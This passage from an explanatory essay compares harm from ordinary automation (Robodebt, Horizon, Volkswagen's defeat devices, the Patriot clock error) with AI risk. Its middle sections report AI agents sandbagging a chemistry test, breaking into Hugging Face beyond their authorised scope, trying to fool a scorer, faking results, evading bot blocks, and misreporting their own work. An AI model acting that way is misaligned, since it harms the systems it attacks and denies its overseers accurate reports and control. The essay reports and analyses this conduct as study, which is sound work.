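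average income = A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed benefit = A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

supposed debt = 13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

The government asked people to explain such differences, sometimes years later, and used the average if they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips. Officials had examined about 20,000 cases a year before the scheme, but with the program they could start that many in a week.

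In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, which brought the compensation for a scheme that was supposed to save money to A$587 million.

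A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. Officials went ahead anyway, so it is generous to say that nobody intended harm.

### Horizon

The program behind Robodebt correctly applied a bad rule, whereas Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, produced wrong totals. Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of the Post Office's branches, and it held them responsible for any missing money.

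One Horizon fault surfaced in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen froze while a sub-postmistress was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash, and each time she pressed Enter, Horizon silently recorded the money again. After four entries, her accounts showed £32,000, so she seemed to be £24,000 short.

British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and a sub-postmaster had little chance of getting that evidence. For years the Post Office also wrongly denied that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely.

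The public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon scandal published the first part of its report in July 2025. It found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, though its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, could not establish the cause in every case. At least 59 others had considered suicide. He also found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that the system's data were accurate.

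### Software or institution?

If the Post Office had investigated each shortfall and believed people who reported faults, Horizon would have caused a lot of annoyance and some corrected accounts, but probably few convictions. Reliable software would have left it with far fewer false shortfalls to prosecute. The faulty software and the Post Office's conduct were both necessary for most of the harm, but the Post Office had many more chances to stop it. As Parnas argued, programmers can't find every bug, which is a good reason not to imprison someone based only on a program's output.

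Officials could have applied Robodebt's unlawful rule by hand, and had sometimes averaged incomes before the scheme. But checking cases by hand was slow, which limited how many people they could wrong. Automation removed that limit, much as the GPS tracker removed the limit Alito described.

Learned systems can make such decisions harder to challenge. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, and Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. A lawyer can check Robodebt's arithmetic by hand, but these parents could not find out why the model had given them a high score. The model chose some of the victims, but much of the damage came from officials who demanded that families repay years of benefits over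 small mistakes.

### Which steps still need people

Conventional automation came first in surveillance, and ordinary databases and accounting programs caused most of the harm in Xinjiang, Australia and Britain. Conventional automation is still the cheapest way to track a phone, match a number plate with a list or join records that share an identity number, and using a language model for any of these tasks would waste money.

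Face recognition has no good rule-based substitute when the police want to find thousands of people in a crowd. A conventional program can search messages for keywords at almost no cost, but it misses anything phrased differently and flags a lot of innocent talk. The realistic alternative to a model is a human reader, who costs thousands of times more. A government that wanted to read everyone's messages used to need something like the Stasi's workforce, including enough people willing to do the job.

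## Whether it matters that ordinary programs have no goals

Most weapons, malware, frauds and surveillance systems serve the goals of a person. People who worry about AI accept this, but they argue that a learned system may also pursue a goal its operator doesn't want and hide that it is doing so, which a program made of written rules can't do. A program made of written rules can still deceive people very well. A program behaves deceptively when it misleads people for somebody's purpose, but it has a deceptive goal only if the purpose is its own and it conceals that purpose from the people who run it.

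### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators test a car's emissions by running it on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. From about 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when this was happening and turned the pollution controls up during the test. On the road the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

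By 2014, researchers at West Virginia University had driven diesel cars with measuring equipment on board and noticed that emissions were higher on the road than in official tests. *How They Did It* (2017), by Moritz Contag and colleagues, describes how the software detected a test by comparing the distance a car had covered with stored curves that matched the official tests. They scanned 926 versions of the engine software and found a possible cheat in 406.

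Volkswagen's engineers and managers, two of whom went to prison in the United States, wanted to cheat emissions tests. The software they used had no such aim and could not improve the deception on its own. When parts began to fail in some cars, engineers suspected that the software was staying in test mode on the road. They rewrote it to check whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, as the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

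Investigators can find out who wrote this kind of deception into a program. It stays the same until somebody rewrites it, and it ends when somebody replaces the code. But regulators took about seven years to expose Volkswagen's, and replacement code can also deceive if the people who write it are dishonest. In 2022 the EU's top court ruled that Volkswagen's replacement software contained another illegal device, because it ran one of the pollution controls fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C.

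### Tests for covert behaviour in 2025

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They used 26 tests covering more than 180 scenarios to look for covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that its user or developer would want.

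In one scenario, OpenAI's model o3 read in a document it came across that the company would not release a model that did too well on a chemistry exam. Although nobody had told o3 to get itself released, its written reasoning then included a plan to get some answers wrong on purpose.

The researchers then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about a set of written principles against covert action before they acted.

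| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These percentages aren't rates for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out covert behaviour. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The models sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added more. The models may therefore have behaved well partly because they detected a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. But nobody wrote a rule that made the models do this, so there is no stored curve to find.

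### How the Hugging Face attack began

In July 2026, agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, outside any invented scenario. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag.

Similar behaviour had started two months earlier with an office task. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to break out through a shared store of software packages and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing protein file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message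 board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened after OpenAI began a new round of exercises on 7 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They examined over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

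ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these impossible tasks set up a message board on 8 July to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says these agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

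### What the agents were after

Within about four hours, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper, and they expected the automatic scorer to check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI had not switched on this check.

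They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. METR had AI models classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
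| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help the other agents | 21 |

Before METR's investigation, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". A Hugging Face engineer likewise thought the agent he had studied wasn't trying to break things. The transcripts contradict Fortune's claim. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

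Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account because that would be social engineering, though that agent was probably also taking part in the hacking. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

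### Did the agents have a deceptive goal?

OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the exercises, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions fit, because OpenAI had told the agents to pass the exercises and had also told them which flaw to use. The agents followed the first instruction but worked around the second.

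When Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents as bots, agents looked for ways around the block. Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises but give the others useful information. This is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to raise its own score. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they volunteered.

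The evidence of hiding is more limited. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, though all those METR found were small, obvious tests. Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". His example of the worst behaviour is an agent that sent Hugging Face malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, which was meant to deceive Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

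Fooling the scorer would still have misled OpenAI's staff, because they rely on its scores to learn what a model can do. So the agents pursued something OpenAI had forbidden and tried to hide it from OpenAI's scorer. That meets part of the definition of a deceptive goal, but it falls far short of a secret plan that lasts beyond the exercise.

METR's conclusions also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to analyse most of the transcripts because they were too long for three people to read. Agents running on the same model made up about 5% of those involved. When Sol summarised the malicious code that had a harmless-sounding description, it left out that the description was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out.

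Nobody has yet identified people who played the role that Volkswagen's engineers did. OpenAI says that the internal research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents had a message board and unauthorised internet access, so training may have rewarded the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforce this sort of misconduct. That could reveal a cause, but probably not anyone who intended the result. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

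### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people use, as the NotPetya attackers did with a Ukrainian accounting program. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, says the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

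When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. According to Socket, OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra used a credential it had found to read Slack messages. In another, it turned off the requirement for a person to approve each action, then scheduled an automatic job.

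Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. A company that gave it 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six serious flags a day, although flags from an automatic monitor can be wrong.

AISI and OpenAI could both be right, because they tested different things. OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding tasks, while AISI looked for supply-chain attacks. OpenAI also acknowledges that its results are limited because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated. A conventional program can also behave differently in two settings, but a programmer can look up the condition that causes the difference.

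### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

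The model had improved in one way, by giving up less easily. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. That makes sense, because the persistence that helps an agent work around a broken link is dangerous when the obstacle is a security rule. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI likewise calls persistence valuable but says it can amplify misalignment.

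These accounts come from the Wall Street Journal's reporting and give no rates. The false progress reports also don't prove that the model had a hidden aim, since it may have lost track of what it did, or training may have rewarded reports that sounded successful. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model, and use further training to reward the right behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers could delete the offending rules, but OpenAI has to change the model's learned behaviour and then test whether it has changed. AISI's December hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show whether that model reports its own work more honestly.

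### Reasons to doubt that these are goals

Some of the sharpest criticism of this research came from AISI's own scientists. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and read human meaning into what the animals did. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videos of his chimpanzee Nim, he concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the AI studies, including weak comparisons and words like "scheming" that assume intent.

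Language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to produce human-sounding reasons. When an agent's text mentions sacrificing itself for its peers, it may reflect the stories people tell about groups in trouble and may not accurately describe what caused the action.

The test environments also made trouble more likely. OpenAI had set impossible exercises, given the agents a store they could all write to, and switched off safeguards. In August, agents from several models attacked real systems during AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed which systems were out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

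Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that.

### What survives the doubts

The reader's explanation is probably right, but the danger remains. The explanation is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, because hiding information becomes useful for achieving an aim that sounds harmless.

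Bad instructions and badly configured networks are also normal. The first break-out attempt that OpenAI describes began with a spreadsheet and some broken links, which could happen in any office. The agents also did some real damage. Besides Hugging Face, Engadget lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and more than 50 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing sites.

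Most of the human terms for what the agents did can be dropped. The Hugging Face transcripts would still show systems that met obstacles and, for days, produced other ways to pursue a result their operator had ruled out. Whether the agents have anything that could be called belief or desire makes little difference to the company being attacked. AISI described the behaviour in its August incident as "possible, sustained, and new", though it was still investigating what the behaviour meant.

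Whether an agent has goals matters more for predicting its future behavior. Better exercises and clearer instructions should prevent most of the harm if an agent breaks rules only to finish an impossible exercise, but not if it carries an aim from one task to another. None of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 establishes that any agent carries such an aim. Apollo's chemistry example comes closest, since the model acted to affect its own release, but the researchers had planted the reason to do so for it to find. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

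So the counterpoint is correct about ordinary programs and partly correct about AI. Learned systems already deceive in ways that nobody programmed or asked for, but so far the deception has mostly served tasks that people gave them.

### A reliable tool in the wrong hands

Ordinary programs' lack of goals protects bystanders when the user means well. A payroll program that can't find a file stops instead of searching a colleague's messages for a password. An ordinary program can still do harm by following a bad rule, as Robodebt did, or by containing a mistake, as Horizon did, but it won't invent a new way to do harm when someone blocks the first.

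A program's lack of goals is an advantage to a malicious user. Volkswagen's software did what its developers intended in millions of cars, and it had no ability to refuse. An AI agent is less dependable because it may refuse the job or exaggerate its success, as Claude did when it gave the GTG-1002 hackers passwords that didn't work. It could also attract police attention by attacking a target its user never chose.

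This unreliability gives the public some protection, but not much. People who download an open model can train it to stop refusing, and the agents in the ARTEX attacks worked well enough to be worth using. Developers are also trying to make agents that stay within their instructions and report honestly on their work. This would remove much of the danger that comes from the AI itself, but criminals would value the same qualities. An agent that followed instructions as reliably as Volkswagen's software and could also adapt to obstacles would be a better criminal tool than ordinary programs or today's agents. Agents trained to obey their operators must therefore also refuse to do serious harm for them.

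When a harmful scheme needs many people, one of them may report it. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors' instructions and told Californian regulators about the test mode, according to the facts the company admitted in its guilty plea. The software itself could not have reported it. The agents at OpenAI could describe in their reasoning what was wrong, but in about 1,300 transcripts METR found none that tried to tell a human.

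## How much of the total danger each supplies

To test whether conventional programs have supplied most of the danger so far, someone would have to count the harm each kind of program has done. The best-known count for conventional programs is more than thirty years old and covers only accidental deaths.

### MacKenzie's count of deaths

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1994), in *Computer-related accidental death*, collected reports from around the world of fatal accidents in which a computer had played a part. He put the total up to the end of 1992 at about 1,100, give or take 1,000, and sorted the deaths by cause:

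- physical faults, such as electrical interference, caused about 4%
- errors in software caused about 3%
- problems in how people and computers worked together caused more than 90%.

The third group included accidents in hospitals, factories, aircraft and the armed forces. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American warship Vincennes misread the output of their computerised combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. MacKenzie concluded that a design flaw alone rarely killed anyone, because several things usually had to go wrong together.

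Almost all of these computers ran conventional programs, so the deaths count toward ordinary automation. But software errors caused only about 30 of them. The computer scientist Tony Hoare took comfort from this. In a passage that Regehr quotes on his blog, Hoare wrote that MacKenzie had found several thousand deaths, only ten or so of them from software errors. His numbers don't match MacKenzie's, but both attribute only a small share of the deaths to software errors. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) objects that Hoare's essay mentions operators only as a source of error, although they also keep such systems running. If operators routinely correct a program's mistakes, a count of deaths will make the program look safer than it is, and a death that occurs when they fail to correct one may be recorded as a human problem.

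MacKenzie's count also leaves out deliberate killings with computerized weapons, the harm that the claim is mostly about. Brian Martin, who reviewed the book in which MacKenzie reprinted the study, complained that it omitted deaths from computers used in weapons. The study counted only accidents. It included the Vincennes case because the crew had mistaken an airliner for a fighter, but it left out people killed by guided missiles aimed at them, since the computers had worked as intended.

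### Why nobody has a newer total

No official count replaced MacKenzie's. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, pointed out that the US government keeps records of all fatal road accidents, then about 40,000 a year, but that no agency was responsible for recording fatal accidents related to software. Peter Neumann (2015) of the research institute SRI has kept a long catalogue of computer failures, with robots and AI as one category among many, but it does not estimate a total.

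Medical records are the most promising source, and they show how uncertain any total would be. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that an American database recorded almost 30,000 deaths from medical device failures between 1985 and 2005. A separate study attributed about 8% of device recalls to faulty software. If software also caused 8% of the deaths, it killed about 2,400 people, more than twice MacKenzie's estimate for the whole world. But a fault that leads to a recall may never have hurt anyone. Jackson also notes that people report perhaps only 1 in 40 device failures. Multiplying by 40 would give 96,000 deaths, which is probably far too high, since a hospital is more likely to report a death than a broken pump.

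People may also fail to notice that a computer was involved. In a 2018 Gresham College lecture on computer-related harm in British hospitals, Martyn Thomas and Harold Thimbleby said that preventable errors are easy to overlook or disguise because the victims are usually already ill. They called for research to establish the scale of the problem.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, thought that companies often hid the details of computer-related accidents for fear of lawsuits and lost business. In the 1980s, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, some fatal. Leveson and Turner called these the most serious computer-related accidents up to then, "at least nonmilitary and admitted". The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) adds that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest,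 so any count based on news reports over-represents dramatic failures.

### What the AI Incident Database counts

The AI Incident Database is the nearest equivalent for AI. Volunteers and staff collect reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The database had 92 incidents when *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed them, and over 1,000 by the time of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Some of that growth must come from wider use of AI and greater interest in its failures, so it doesn't show that AI became ten times as dangerous in four years.

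Williams and Yampolskiy found some degree of malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents. In three, people manipulated an AI system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two were hacks, and one was a faked recording of a public official. In the last two, the programs themselves could be seen as malicious. A video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and bots on Wikipedia kept undoing one another's edits. If those incidents were typical, more than nine tenths of AI incidents would be accidents, which doesn't fit the idea that the danger comes from people who intend harm. But the database probably undercounts deliberate harm, because swindlers don't report their own crimes. In 2025 alone, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of internet crime that mentioned AI, about twenty times as many incidents as the database had collected for all years.

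The database also includes some incidents involving ordinary automation. Among its early entries are the Soviet nuclear false alarm of 1983 and the death of a worker killed by an industrial robot at a Volkswagen factory in 2015. Neither machine is known to have learned from data, and the Wikipedia bots probably followed written rules.

| Record | What it counts | Period | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
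| MacKenzie's study | Deaths | Up to 1992 | Left out |
| American medical device records | Deaths and injuries, whether or not software was at fault | 1985–2005 | Not counted separately |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, including near misses | Mostly since the 2010s | Included when reported |
| FBI complaints that mention AI | Complaints and money lost | 2025 | Nearly all of it |

Dividing one row of this table by another would produce a meaningless number. One incident can be an offensive caption or a fatal crash, and there is no way to convert stolen savings into deaths. The records also cover very different amounts of use. By 1992 conventional computers had been running factories, aircraft and hospitals for decades, whereas most of the AI systems in the database were new.

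Road deaths are easier to compare, but it is still hard to say which tool was responsible. *On Robots Killing People* (Schneier on Security, 2023) reports that official estimates had implicated Tesla's Autopilot in more than 40 deaths since January 2016. Autopilot recognised objects with a learned system, but in those years it also relied on many written rules for steering and braking. Some of the crashes might also have happened without Autopilot.

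### The computer, the missile or the commander

The National Research Council observes that accidents usually have several causes and that software is rarely the only one. This makes it hard to divide the deaths between kinds of technology.

In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery should have tried to shoot it down but didn't. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, but its computer stored one tenth slightly inaccurately, and the error grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours the timing was off by a third of a second, during which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Restarting the computer would have fixed the problem. The US Army had warned its crews about very long running times but hadn't specified a limit, and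 the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

These soldiers make up nearly all of the deaths that MacKenzie attributed to software errors. Yet the Iraqis fired the missile, and the soldiers would have died anyway without a Patriot battery. Their deaths are blamed on software only because people expected it to save them. The same reasoning applies to an airliner that crashed in Guam in 1997. According to the National Research Council, a properly configured altitude warning system would almost certainly have prevented the crash.

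In Afghanistan, an American soldier used a GPS receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike, then changed its low battery. By design, the receiver started up with its own position as the coordinates. He pressed "Fire", and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The program worked as its designers had specified, the bomb hit the given coordinates, and the soldier had reason to think he had already entered the right ones. A report could fairly blame the designers, the device, the soldier's training or the bomb.

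One test is whether each cause was necessary. The strike would have killed nobody without the bomb, and probably nobody on its own side without the faulty design. By this test, the bomb and the design are each responsible for all three deaths, so their shares add up to 200%. Courts avoid this by splitting the blame. After an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 159 people, a jury assigned 17% of the responsibility to a supplier of its navigation technology, according to eWeek. That share equals about 27 deaths, but another jury could have chosen a different percentage.

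Deliberate killings are morally simpler but no easier to count. Most people would blame the commander who ordered a missile strike. But if computers are dangerous because people use them for harm, we have to count some of the deaths against the computer that guided the missile. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 160,000 deaths in organised violence in 2024. If we assigned a tenth of them, an invented fraction, to conventional guidance and targeting computers, the total for that year alone would be 16,000, more than fourteen times MacKenzie's estimate for all accidents up to 1992. If we assigned them all to the weapons, as Lanier's argument about actuators suggests, the computers' total would be zero.

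Williams and Yampolskiy see a similar problem with AI. Punishing an AI system would be meaningless, so a person or company has to take the blame, but the owner, operator, manufacturer and designer may all have contributed. They think autonomous weapons make accidents more dangerous mainly because the weapons are built to kill, not because their programs fail in new ways.

### Comparing AI with what people could already do

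Marginal risk avoids some of these arguments about blame by asking how much less harm there would be without the new tool. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which is about AI models that anyone can download. They proposed six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, for example from web searches or closed models.
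3. Take account of existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to bioweapons, and found that most of the studies had skipped some steps. In most cases, the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk, so the risk could still be large.

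Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might do what used to require a team of experts. If so, the marginal risk would be large for some kinds of misuse. The argument depends on what people could already do without AI, so it has to be checked for each kind of attack. It is fairly convincing for breaking into an unfamiliar computer network and much less so for stealing accounts using passwords that criminals can already buy.

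Marginal risk can't divide the total danger into shares, though. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that swindlers would find 100 victims with robocalls alone, 120 with AI agents alone, and 130 with both. Removing the agents would save 30 people, and removing the robocalls would save 10. The other 90 aren't counted in either tool's marginal risk. A defender of the claim could assign them to robocalls because robocalls came first, but that would be a choice of accounting method.

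### Why rare disasters decide the answer

The problems above concern past harm, but expected harm also includes disasters that have never happened.

Suppose that ordinary automation kills 10,000 people a year, and that AI has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a billion. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) AI's expected toll is

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 deaths a year

so ordinary automation supplies only about 1% of the total, even though it has caused every death so far. Now add a 0.01% chance each year that a computer's false alarm starts a nuclear war that kills a billion people. This adds 100,000 expected deaths to ordinary automation's side, and its share rises to about 10%.

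| Assumption | Expected deaths a year from ordinary automation | Expected deaths a year from AI | Share from ordinary automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accidental nuclear war; 0.1% chance of AI disaster | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% chance of accidental war; 0.1% chance of AI disaster | 110,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 0.01% chance of each | 110,000 | 100,000 | 52% |
| 0.01% chance of accidental war; no chance of AI disaster | 110,000 | 0 | 100% |

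The 10,000 deaths that happen every year hardly affect the result unless the chance of an AI disaster is tiny. Doubling them to 20,000 would raise the share in the second row from about 10% to just under 11%. A better version of MacKenzie's count therefore wouldn't settle the claim about share for anyone who takes either disaster seriously.

Experience won't settle the question soon either. If the chance of an AI disaster were 0.1% a year, there would be a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a safe decade would be almost as likely at that risk as at zero risk. Computers have helped watch for nuclear attacks for about 65 years without starting a war, but there would be about an even chance of that record even if the risk had been 1% a year. The record is good evidence that accidental nuclear war is not very likely in any given year, but it can't show whether the yearly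 chance is 0.01% or 0.1%.

The example also counts all of AI's billion deaths as marginal, although people might be able to cause some of them without AI.

### The survey of 272 experts

Forecasts of real disasters are the only available substitute for experience. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people who work on AI risk about 24 kinds of danger. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 people, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

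Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

Experts estimated an average 21% chance of catastrophe from AI used in weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%), and 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This category covers only human misuse. For AI misalignment, a separate category, the estimate fell from about 17% to 9% with the same efforts. These experts were therefore at least as worried about people using AI as a weapon as about AI pursuing the wrong goals, which fits the part of the claim that blames people. When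 all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%.

These figures are less alarming than they look, because an event can count as catastrophic for its financial losses alone. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. Even the new threshold is below one estimate of what Americans lost to online scams and crimes in 2025. So multiplying 21% by a million deaths would not give a sensible estimate of expected deaths.

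People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants may have imagined different policies when asked about practical efforts.

The larger problem for the claim about share is that all 24 risks come from AI. The experts didn't estimate how likely conventional malware or a faulty warning system was to cause the same losses. Nobody asked them how many of the attacks would happen without AI either, so their 21% doesn't measure how much risk AI adds.

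### Forecasts of nuclear war and AI disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament at least produced estimates of the risks from nuclear weapons and AI on the same scale. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts, who made forecasts and debated them in teams. The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100 from the superforecasters and from the experts on each subject.

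| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the experts thought an AI catastrophe was more likely. Both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction.

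No well-known survey covers conventional automation separately. The tournament's forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear war, but not how many wars would start with a computer's mistake. If one in ten nuclear catastrophes started that way, which is a guess, conventional warning computers would have a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe by the superforecasters' estimates, against 2.1% for AI, or about a sixth of the two combined. By the experts' estimates, it would be 0.8% against 12%, or about a sixteenth. To match AI, false alarms would have to cause more than half of nuclear catastrophes by the superforecasters' estimates, and by the experts' estimates they couldn't match it even if they caused all of them.

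This comparison leaves out other disasters that conventional programs might cause, such as a cyberattack on power grids. It also doesn't account for overlap, since AI might give a false warning or help someone start a nuclear war. But it suggests that someone can't defend the claim about share of the total danger just by pointing to nuclear weapons. They would also have to believe that AI disasters are considerably less likely than these forecasters thought, or that computers are likely to start a nuclear war by accident.

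The institute has since returned to both subjects. In a 2024 survey, nuclear experts gave a median chance of 5% that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave 1%. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because 10 million deaths is a much lower threshold than a tenth of humanity. In another project, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

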